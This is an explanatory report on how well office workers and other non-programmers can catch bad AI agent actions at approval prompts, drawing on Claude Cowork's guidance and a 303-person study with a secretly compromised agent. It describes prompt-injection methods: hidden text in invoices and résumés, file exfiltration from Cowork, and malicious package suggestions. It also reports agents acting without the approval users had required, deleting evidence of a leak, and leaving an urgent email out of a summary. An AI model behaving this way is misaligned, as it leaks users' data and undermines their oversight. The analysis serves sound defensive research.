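# What non-technical domain experts can and cannot verify when approving AI agent actions

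## What an approval asks of a person and how catches are measured

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as email, files, a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer). Many agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. Programmers are still the largest group of users, but the person asked may now be an accountant, a nurse, a lawyer or an office manager. Safety then depends partly on what that person can recognise as wrong.

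A domain expert here is someone skilled in the subject of the work but not in software or security. A security specialist finds and stops attacks on computer systems. No published study seems to have tested both groups on the same agent requests, so any comparison of which bad actions each group catches, and what helps them catch more, has to draw on separate experiments with different tasks.

### From a task to an approval prompt

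A finance manager might ask an agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices against the company's ledger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents of this kind work. A language model receives the task and descriptions of the available tools, then produces a structured request to use one of them. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This loop can run hundreds of times before the task ends.

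The harness can also hold a request and show the user a message, called an approval prompt, to get their agreement first. Suppose the manager gets three of these prompts in one morning. The agent asks to run a script (a short program it has just written to match invoice numbers), to open a supplier's website and fetch a missing invoice, and to email a spreadsheet of unmatched items to the company's outside auditor.

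Whether all three prompts appear depends on the product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common design in which the agent searches the web and reads files without notifying the user, notifies the user of medium-risk actions without stopping, and waits for the user to approve, reject or modify actions that are risky, irreversible or costly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientists, in which the agent freely edits files in the user's own project folders but asks before writing anywhere else. Under rules like these, the visit to the supplier's website might well go through without a prompt, even though an attack can reach the agent through a web page.

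Approval prompts are common, but they don't cover every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval at run time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission setting, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave the user no way to approve or deny anything. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had set that permission to "Needs approval", and they reproduced the behaviour at least three times. Results on how well people answer prompts therefore apply only to actions that trigger one.

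### What can go wrong

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice to send the supplier list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the result is data exfiltration, which is when an attacker causes data to be transferred to someone who should not have it.

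Over-disclosure also puts data in the wrong hands, but without an attacker. The agent shares more than its user would want, for instance by attaching the full ledger when the auditor needed twelve rows. A *Guardian* report of September 2026, which Michael and Roesner cite among the dangers of agents, seems to describe such a case. According to the report, Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer turned up at his house.

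A subtle error is a mistake that looks plausible and triggers no warning. For example, the agent might count a credit note twice, so that a supplier appears to owe the company money. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 36 participants that included the programming equivalent, faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed the faults while feeling confident about their review.

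These categories aren't parallel, so it makes little sense to ask which one people catch best. Injection is a cause, and the same planted text could produce a leak, a destructive act such as deleting the ledger, or a skewed report in which a fraudulent invoice counts as paid. Zhong and colleagues separated causes from effects in their analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Injection was a cause in 21 of the reports, and a plain wrong action by the model was a cause in 130. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. The reports mostly concern coding agents and include only problems that someone noticed and published, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an office user would meet each problem.

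The distinction matters for the person approving because an approval prompt usually shows an action but not what led to it. If planted text makes the agent misstate a supplier's balance, the manager sees the same wrong figure that an ordinary miscalculation would have produced, and her knowledge of the account might help her catch it. That knowledge helps much less if the text makes the agent run a malicious command. A single "catch rate for prompt injection" could therefore measure different abilities, depending on what the injected instruction does.

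### Three conditions for a catch

A person can catch a bad action by judgment rather than luck only if the evidence is on the screen, they look at it, and they can interpret it. Subject knowledge and security training mainly affect interpretation, so they help little when the evidence is missing or the person doesn't look.

The script is the hardest to check. Approval prompts for commands generally show the text of the command and not its effects, and Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports partly to prompts that were uninformative in this way. A one-line request to run a named Python file looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. If the prompt displays the whole script, a security specialist can probably read it, but the finance manager can't. The specialist loses that advantage when the harmful part lies elsewhere, because everyone sees the same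 harmless-looking command. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary command to build a program triggers a script hidden in a compromised software component, and this script reads the user's login key.

The manager knows her suppliers, so she would likely question a visit to the website of a company she has never dealt with. An address that differs from the real one by a single character is harder to spot, though a specialist's habits should help. Neither of them can judge the page's contents when approving the visit, because the agent has not opened it yet. If the page holds planted instructions, the first visible sign will be a later request, which may look unrelated.

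The email is the action the manager can judge best. She knows who the auditor is, what the auditor asked for and which figures are confidential, and a security specialist from outside the finance department may know none of this. Her advantage depends on the prompt showing the attachment's contents as well as its name, and on the file's history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user had forbidden. Suppose the agent copied employees' bank details into the spreadsheet twenty steps earlier, for a legitimate comparison. The comparison was fine, and so is sending a spreadsheet to the auditor, but together they leak the bank details. The trace, the record of the agent's steps, contains the evidence, but a reviewer has to be willing to piece it together.

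The double-counted credit note may never appear in an approval prompt. It is in the finished reconciliation, which the manager is fully qualified to check, but to be sure of the figure she might have to redo much of the work she gave the agent to save time.

### Why people stop looking

Research on inattentive supervisors predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described control rooms in process industries where machines handled routine operation and people monitored them and stepped in when something failed. She argued that skills deteriorate without use and that rarely needed knowledge becomes harder to retrieve, so automation removes the practice that good supervision depends on. She suspected that the plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Similarly, a finance manager who reconciled invoices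 by hand for ten years is better prepared to supervise an agent than a successor who has only ever approved the agent's version.

Bainbridge also cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. She noted that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" requires even less attention. She also thought that a person told to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task" if the computer was given the job because it decides better than a person. This last argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that reconciles invoices may be faster than a manager without being better at judging whether a disputed charge is reasonable, and in that case the manager can still check the agent's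 decision against her own judgment.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and related scenarios, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. Students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six such events, compared with 0.18 for students without one. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. The finance manager would make an omission error if she took the absence of a warning as a sign that the spreadsheet was safe to send. She would make a commission error if she accepted the agent's description of a file as "unmatched items only" when the payroll column was visible.

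Expertise does not seem to protect people much from complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), novices and experts alike become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not overcome this. So there is no strong reason to assume that security specialists look more carefully at the fortieth prompt of the day than accountants do, even if they understand more of it.

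Habituation is the decline in a person's attention to repeated prompts or warnings. Agents can easily cause it. Wang and colleagues note that one request to a coding agent can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command or call to another program, and they describe the resulting approval fatigue as the method's main drawback. Some users stop reviewing prompts altogether and let the agent's actions go through automatically. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

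People can also choose to check less. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users, people reported checking less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or once the system had done well for a while. This can be sensible, since verification takes time and effort. It goes wrong when the earlier successes were on easy tasks and the next task is hard, or when an attacker has set up the next task.

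### Measuring catches

The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that reviewers refuse or flag. The unsafe approval rate is the share of those items that they let through. A catch rate is easy to misread on its own, because a manager who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100% but prevents the agent from doing any useful work. Interpreting it also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless or correct items that reviewers refuse or flag.

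Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which people study 25 faces and then see only those 25 again. Someone who answers "yes, I saw this one" each time gets a perfect score, but so would a person with total amnesia who always says yes. The test needs new faces mixed in with the old. Wixted calls leaving them out a surprisingly common mistake, and an experiment that showed approvers only attacks would have the same flaw.

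Signal detection theory, the framework from which these measures come, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the underlying model, every request arouses some suspicion, harmful requests arouse more on average, and the reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. The index d' is the distance between the average suspicion that harmful and harmless requests arouse. A d' of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

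The threshold is separate from skill, but differences in threshold can look like differences in skill. One of Wixted's hypothetical participants has a hit rate (the theory's name for the catch rate) of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Another has a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Both have a d' of 2.0. The second person is only readier to say yes, but would look like the better judge if only hit rates were compared.

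The remedy for a falling catch rate also depends on whether the approver's threshold for refusing or their ability to spot faults has changed. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their threshold has changed but their ability to see faults has not, so remedies aimed at the threshold work. Those remedies would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see faults. Similarly, a tired approver might catch fewer errors because they have become more reluctant to refuse or because they have stopped reading, and the lower catch rate doesn't show which.

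The index is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for harmful and harmless items, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no data are not enough to test this. The index also cannot be calculated when one of the rates is exactly 0% or 100%. This happens easily in small studies, and researchers then have to apply a correction.

Even a respectable d' can feel poor in daily use because harmful requests are rare. Suppose an approver with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% sees 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful. The approver stops 3 of the harmful requests and lets 2 through, but also refuses about 100 of the 995 harmless ones. Only about one refusal in 34 is justified, and each of the others delays the work and may lead to an argument with the agent about why it has stopped.

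The d' here is about 1.5. If an approver grew tired of the interruptions and cut false alarms to 1% without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they would refuse only about 10 harmless requests, but their catch rate would fall from 60% to roughly 21%. Catching 60% at that lower false alarm rate would require a d' of about 2.6. To reach that, the approver would have to get better at telling the requests apart, or the prompt would have to show more of what separates them.

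## Claude Cowork: office workers asked to watch for attacks

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. It already sold Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and had noticed customers also using it for almost everything besides programming. The launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), presented the new product as a simpler way for "anyone—not just developers" to use an agent this way. The user gives the agent access to a folder and describes a result, such as a spreadsheet of expenses compiled from screenshots. The agent makes a plan and works through it.

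Anthropic warned customers that the agent might misread an instruction and delete files, and that attackers might try to redirect it through content on the internet. It acknowledged that this could be some customers' first tool that went beyond simple conversation. A help page listed four precautions. It told users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from the agent, let it use the Chrome browser only on trusted sites, and be careful about extending its internet access. It also told them to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

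On launch day, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026) that he did not think it fair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to watch for attacks. He credited Anthropic for its honest warnings, since no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. He also liked that Cowork confined the agent to the folders the user had shared, which was safer than his own habit of running Claude Code with the permission checks off.

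In a trial run that illustrates his worry, Willison asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. Cowork began by running a command to list recently changed files, and Willison inferred from the file path in the command that it was working in a sealed-off environment. An accountant could have read the short description that came with the command, but the path would have meant nothing to her. Cowork then recommended three drafts. Willison needed only familiarity with his own work, not programming knowledge, to notice that one of them, a set of upgrade instructions, had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for his blog.

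Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that researchers at the security company PromptArmor had found a way to use prompt injection to make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker.

### The guidance in autumn 2026

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Cowork became generally available in April 2026 and reached the web and phones in July. In September Anthropic began merging it with the Claude chatbot, so that any conversation can turn into an agent task. As a result, people may now be supervising an agent without having decided to use one.

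By late November, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divided the agent's tools into two groups. Read tools let it take in content, for example by opening an inbox or taking a screenshot. Write tools let it act, for example by deleting a file, running a command or creating a calendar invitation. For a prompt injection to work, the agent must read something from outside the sources the user controls and be able to do something harmful. Removing either condition makes an attack harder.

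Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three approval modes:

- **Manual:** Claude pauses before actions, and the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny".
- **Auto:** an automatic check reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user.
- **Skip:** Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions.

Users can also set permissions for each tool in a connector, which is a link to an outside service such as an email account. Users can easily misread how these settings interact with the modes. A tool marked "Needs approval" triggers a prompt in Manual mode, but in Auto mode it runs without one unless the automatic check flags the action. A tool marked "Always allow" generally skips both the prompt and the automatic check. A newer setting, "Always ask", is meant to trigger a prompt in every mode, but it covers only the chosen tool,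 and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool.

Vonk's *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026) listed Manual as the default when the merger began in September. Weeks later, an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans. Anthropic had found in a test of its programming agent that the automatic check stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan mostly still start in Manual. A self-employed bookkeeper might therefore never see a prompt for an email that a bookkeeper in a large company would have to approve. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* had promised that nothing would ship until the user had reviewed and approved it, but in Auto an email can go out without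 that review.

Anthropic also narrowed its promise about deletions. The October version of *Use Claude Cowork safely* said that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". A month later, Anthropic wrote that Claude asks by default and that the protection does not cover computer use, in which the agent clicks and types on the user's own screen. Claude asks before using each application this way, but once the user approves an application, Claude can use it to change or delete files outside the connected folders. The guidance recommends keeping backups but mentions no special prompt for overwriting a file, the most common harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

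Anthropic tells users they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It asks them to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention or the task growing beyond their request, and to stop the task if something seems off. This partly answers Willison, because a person can notice that a task has grown without being able to read code. But Anthropic has also kept its original advice to monitor for signs of prompt injection.

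Under Anthropic's guidance, users are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and changes to data. This includes scheduled tasks, which run while the user is away and, as Anthropic acknowledges, can't be monitored in real time. Anthropic recommends limiting these to low-risk work and reviewing the results after each run. Ordinary tasks have a milder version of the same problem, since users aren't watching for attacks if they use Cowork as Anthropic advertises it, by describing an outcome, choosing to "step away" and returning to finished work.

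### What an office worker can judge

No published study seems to have tested office workers on these instructions. The table sorts the instructions by the knowledge each decision requires, assuming the screen shows the relevant details.

| What the user has to assess | What an office worker can usually judge | What she probably can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a folder | Whether it holds payroll, client or personal records | Whether a document in it contains planted instructions |
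| An outgoing message | The recipient, the wording and whether the attachment belongs | Data in parts of the attachment she hasn't seen |
| A purchase | The item, the price and whether she wanted it | Whether a convincing payment page is genuine |
| A permanent deletion | Whether she still needs the named files | Whether other software depends on them |
| Use of an application | Whether the task needs it | What the agent will do once inside |
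| An unexpected file or website | Whether it has an obvious connection to the task | Whether there is a technical reason for using it |
| A command or script | Whether its description fits the task | Whether it does what the description claims |
| A network request | Whether she recognises the address | What data it carries and who receives it |
| An extension's permissions | Whether she needs the extension | Whether the permissions are excessive |

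Folder access is probably the decision that suits her best. She can make it before the task starts, without time pressure, and it depends on knowing what the files are. Her colleagues can also help. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to consult their leadership and the data's owner when appropriate.

Unexpected files and websites are harder to judge, because agents do unexpected things for good reasons. In Willison's trial, one simple request led to 44 web searches. Stopping the task at every unfamiliar step would cause constant false alarms. A narrow instruction makes out-of-place steps easier to notice. If the manager asks only for March invoices, a visit to the payroll folder stands out more than it would after a request to "sort out the accounts".

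Network settings can mislead even a careful user. Cowork lets users or their employers limit which internet addresses the agent's code can contact, but these limits don't apply to web searches, web page fetches or connectors. Someone who allowed only two trusted sites could reasonably but wrongly believe that the agent couldn't reach any others.

Anthropic tells users to evaluate the permissions an extension requests before installing it, and notes that some extensions run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program. An office manager has no realistic way to evaluate these permissions. She can follow Anthropic's other suggestion and stick to verified extensions from its directory, but then she is relying on someone else's check.

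The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends software that inspects the agent's actions as they happen and blocks dangerous combinations, such as reading many files and then writing to an outside destination. Anthropic asks lay users to notice a similar pattern themselves. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, employers can send records of tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their security teams, but a self-employed bookkeeper has no such team.

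Checking the finished work for errors is different from watching for attacks. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, by a marketing manager at the company, suggests choosing tasks whose output the user can judge in 15 seconds, and handing over the tedious middle of the job, such as extracting and reconciling data. That may be enough time to see that a report has the wrong columns or covers the wrong month, but not to find a double-counted credit note.

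### Other agents and the case for user control

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also depends on its users. *Understanding prompt injections* says that OpenAI often designs agents to ask for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI asks users to check that the action looks correct and that they are comfortable with the information it shares. An office worker can mostly judge these things. However, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or deny actions in ChatGPT's agent mode when they tested it.

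OpenAI also lists Watch Mode among its controls, which requires the user to supervise the agent during certain sensitive tasks. Similarly, Anthropic's browser agent needs approval for every action on some websites, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Both measures make it more likely that someone is at the screen when it matters, but they don't help that person interpret what is on it. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited also suggest that attention would fade during a long task.

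OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more promising design. OpenAI argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests, and that filters usually miss them. It therefore tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A manager who can't interpret a raw network request can still recognise a list of her employees' addresses. However, she can only catch transfers that the safeguard detects, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often users refuse when they should.

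Other companies also rely on users for security. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that all of them kept the user involved in security. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let them write rules for the agent. No product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action matched the user's intentions. The survey used public documentation up to April 2026, so it may have missed internal safeguards, and it predates Anthropic's decision to make automatic checking the default. It also counts both choosing a folder and judging a command halfway through a task as user involvement, although choosing a folder is much easier.

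There are good reasons to keep the user in control. Wang and colleagues argue that instructions are often imprecise and that some of the missing context exists only in the user's head. No model, however capable, can act on the auditor's request for totals and not names unless someone supplies it. A model that checks another model may also be misled by the same planted text, whereas a rule that confines the agent to one folder works the same way every time. They also take the fact that companies have independently settled on user control as evidence that it is reliable. That argument is weaker, since companies might also prefer user control because it is cheap to build or shifts responsibility to the customer.

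These arguments support having users set the goal and the limits, but they don't show that users can recognise an attack. Besides asking users to watch for attacks, Anthropic trains the model to resist planted instructions, scans incoming content and runs the agent's code in an isolated environment. Its advice about access also protects people who would never spot an injection. For example, an agent that can't send anything can't follow a planted instruction to send a user's files away.

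Ordinary office work often requires the dangerous combination of reading content from outsiders and sending information out. The finance manager's agent, for example, has to read invoices written by outsiders and then email a spreadsheet to the auditor. Anthropic's advice to keep financial documents away from Cowork would rule out this job, although Anthropic also suggests using Cowork to turn receipts into expense reports. She could let the agent reconcile the invoices with no means of sending anything, then email the spreadsheet herself. This would be slightly less convenient but would make a leak much less likely, though she would still have to check the figures.

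## Hidden instructions in résumés, emails and code: a study of 303 people

Anthropic's guidance assumes that an office worker can notice when an agent has started to serve somebody else. Li and colleagues reported the closest thing to a test of that assumption in February 2026. They built a platform called HAT-Lab and gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that had been secretly compromised. The researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, and most people had noticed nothing.

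### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the participants, 70% were under 35, about half used AI models every day, and nearly 90% had a degree. IT and technical workers were the largest occupational group, with 119 people. Another 53 worked in business and finance, and 24 in healthcare.

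Each person did three of nine tasks, in a role such as a project manager choosing between job candidates. They could talk to the agent and open the documents or inbox it was using. The tutorial encouraged them to focus on the work, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the agent would misbehave. The table lists what was wrong in each result and where a careful user could have looked for the evidence.

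| Task | What was wrong | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | "University" had a German spelling | In the letter |
| Choose a candidate from CVs | The agent overrated one applicant | In the visible CVs |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | The patient's score was dangerously high, although the patient was not severely depressed | In the patient's answers |
| Assess a job applicant's code | The agent misjudged its quality and security | In the code |
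| Suggest a software package | The package was a malicious imitation of a real one | In the exact name of the package |
| Answer a question with sources | The agent made up citations | On the cited pages, or in their absence |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | The flight booking mentioned recent heart surgery | In the booking form |
| Review and answer emails | The agent sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the exchange | Mostly gone |
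| Compare ways to travel | One company's fare was $10 too high | In that company's own price |

The nine tasks involve different dangers, so an average across all of them doesn't measure how often people caught prompt injection. In the flight booking, the agent disclosed too much by carrying over the health details from the earlier task, without an attacker's help. The wrong fare came from a tampered tool. Most of the other problems began with planted text, but the harm ranged from a misspelled word to a data leak.

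The CV task resembles a practice already found in real résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills in letters the same colour as the page. Some of the résumés were several years old, so the applicants may have been trying to fool simple keyword filters. A recruiter supervising an agent would probably see only a mediocre candidate ranked a little too high. Zhang and colleagues found the hidden text by comparing the page as a person sees it with the text that software extracts from the file, which a recruiter who only looks at the page can't do.

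Li and colleagues also varied the warning. Each participant got one of three kinds:

- **Static notice:** a single warning at the start, much like a website's cookie banner.
- **Persistent reminder:** a small icon and warning next to every response from the agent.
- **Interrupting alert:** a dialog that stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and that the user had to acknowledge before continuing.

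The main question was whether the participant had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. They then asked what had seemed wrong, and counted an answer as accurate identification if it correctly described how the attack worked.

### What people noticed

The rate of noticing was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer people could explain the problem. The rate of accurate identification was 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

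Li and colleagues describe these figures as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of tasks. The static group had 183 people, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%. If each person did three tasks, however, the group did 549 tasks, and noticing something in 47 of them gives 8.6%. The other rates also fit this reading, at 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. In another table, the researchers count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably at least once in three tasks. The 8.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten people never notice attacks, but it is the more relevant figure for judging whether someone will notice a particular attack.

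The paper also reports conflicting group sizes. Li and colleagues write that they randomly assigned people to the warnings, in groups of 101, 103 and 99. Their tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only these sizes fit the reported percentages. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such an uneven split. If the researchers ran the conditions at different times or recruited for them separately, some of the difference in results between warnings could come from differences between the people in each group.

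That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since 25.0% is almost three times 8.6%. But the alert's lead over the reminder, 45 tasks to 36 out of 180 each, could easily be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning has to interrupt, but their noticing rates support a weaker claim, that a warning that stays visible or reappears is better than one shown only at the start. Even that comparison is against a weak baseline, because only 24% of people confirmed that they had noticed the static notice.

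Every task contained a problem, so the study has no false alarm rate, like Wixted's memory test without new faces. Some people may have answered "yes" only because an alert popped up, and might have done so even if the agent's work had been fine. The higher rate of accurate identification suggests that the alert did more than make people more willing to say yes, unless its wording revealed the answer.

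The alert also had an advantage over one in a real product, because the researchers knew where the problems were and the dialog appeared when the output was suspicious. A product would have to detect suspicious output itself. It would miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, which would teach people to click through the alerts. A session of about 40 minutes is too short to show much of this habituation.

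For a domain expert, the useful figure is how many people knew enough to reject the result, which lies somewhere between the figures for noticing and accurate identification. A nurse who adds up the questionnaire and finds that the score is wrong has protected the patient, but she wouldn't count under accurate identification if she had no idea that someone hid text in the file. Noticing is too broad because it includes people who were unsure or were suspicious of the wrong thing.

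The participants also worked with an agent for a while and answered questions about it afterward, rather than responding to approval prompts for a single email or command. Some may have forgotten a passing doubt by the time they were asked, and others may have had doubts only because the question suggested them. In the published questionnaire for the cover letter task, the question about anything unusual comes shortly before one that reveals the manipulation. If people filled in these questionnaires one task at a time, they already knew of one attack when they answered about the next, which would have raised the rates.

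*AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative tactics in AI conversations, avoids part of this problem. Participants could flag a message as they read it, and the researchers separately recorded whether participants went along with the decision the AI was steering them towards. HAT-Lab would have been more informative about approvals if it had also recorded what people decided, for instance how many hired the overrated candidate.

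Some behavioural evidence suggests that people miss planted text even when they do the work themselves. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, had 39 people complete web tasks without an agent and logged what they typed and clicked. In one attack, a privacy policy contained malicious instructions and a false justification for collecting data that the task didn't need. Thirty-eight people accepted the policy, and 35 went on to enter sensitive information inappropriate for the task. The personal details belonged to a fictional character, so people had less reason to guard them, although the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and an approver who accepts a long document without reading it would give an agent no protection against what is in it.

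### Easy and hard checks

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with the static notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by verification cost, the time and effort it takes to check whether an output is right. Once the alert has stopped someone, a misspelled word in a letter is easy to find, and checking a search result takes a few clicks. But a traveller can find the inflated fare only by suspecting the price of the option the agent didn't recommend and looking it up elsewhere.

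The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small number of people. The 60 people in the alert group did different sets of tasks, so only about 20 did each one. The percentages in the right-hand column correspond to roughly 8, 10, 3 and 3 people. The difference between the first two tasks and the last two is probably real, but the exact figures could change a lot if the experiment were repeated. Li and colleagues also don't seem to have directly measured how much effort verification took. They sorted the tasks into easy and hard ones to explain the results they had.

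The email task may instead have been hard because the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, leaving little for an alarmed user to check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a hijacked agent marks an urgent email as read and leaves it out of an innocent-looking summary for the user. The alert in the study mainly affected whether people looked for a problem. An approval screen showing the recipient and contents before the email went out would have let them see what the agent was about to send.

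The medical task complicates the explanation in the opposite direction, because people noticed something in just 7.3% of cases even though the questionnaire has only nine questions and totalling the answers takes about a minute. A quick check doesn't help if nobody thinks to make it, and people may read a high depression score as a finding about the patient rather than an error by the agent.

Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, and still missed nearly all instances of it. Li and colleagues call this an "Awareness-Action Gap" and argue that knowing about a risk does not make people act more safely. But if the severity question for this task followed the published example, participants read about the manipulation before rating how serious it was. Their ratings would then show that they understood the danger once it was pointed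 out, but would be little evidence of what they were aware of while working.

It's also doubtful how well the 7.3% figure applies to clinicians. Only 24 participants worked in healthcare, while about a hundred would have done the medical task if participants were split roughly evenly across the three sets of tasks, so most of the people judging the report probably had no medical training.

### Warnings that reassured people

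People who missed an attack often said they trusted AI agents more after the experiment than before, especially if they had seen the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Several others took the warnings as a sign of a careful, well-monitored system.

Their reasoning is understandable. A building with smoke detectors is safer than one without, and a person who hears an alarm and finds no fire might conclude that the detectors are sensitive. In HAT-Lab, however, there was a real attack every time, so the people who acknowledged the alert, found nothing and carried on drew the wrong conclusion. In the alert group, those who missed the attacks also found the experience more pleasant, rating it 4.59 out of 5, against 3.96 for those who noticed one.

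Li and colleagues see the high ratings as good news, since users evidently tolerate being interrupted. But the same ratings can mislead a company that is testing a new warning. The users who misunderstand the warning are the happiest, so it would score well in satisfaction surveys even if most users misunderstood it. To test whether the warning works, the company would need to plant known errors and count how many people catch them.

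The reported change in trust comes from a single question at the end of the study, which did not later check whether people supervised their agents less. The question also covered all three tasks together, and participants may have been responding to how useful the agent was. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that warnings can do no harm. For example, an accountant who sees a security icon beside every answer may come to think that someone else is responsible for security.

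### The "expert's paradox"

According to the study, experts did worse than other people. With the static notice, "domain professionals" noticed something in 6.8% of tasks and "general users" in 9.6%. In the task about software packages, the figures were 0.0% and 8.1%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output, but trust that the agent is working as it should.

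The label "domain professionals" is misleading for anyone interested in accountants and nurses, because Li and colleagues use it for people with advanced IT or coding expertise. The tables list 119 of them, exactly the number of participants in IT and technical jobs, so the nurses, bankers and teachers seem to have been among the general users. If the finding is right, programmers did worse than a group that included many non-technical experts.

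It may not be right. The 6.8% and 9.6% correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342. Two equally good groups would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, and more often if we account for each person contributing three tasks. IT professionals also did slightly worse with the reminder (18.4% against 21.5%) and with the alert (22.2% against 26.5%). The consistent direction is weak evidence of a real difference, but even the three groups together don't rule out chance.

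The coding tasks had fewer participants, so the 8.1% among general users could be as few as three people out of 37. In the other coding task, where the agent assessed an applicant's code, the rates were 9.1% for IT professionals and 13.5% for general users. The researchers recommended the coding tasks for people in IT or with more than three years of coding experience, so some of those counted as general users may have been capable programmers with a different job title.

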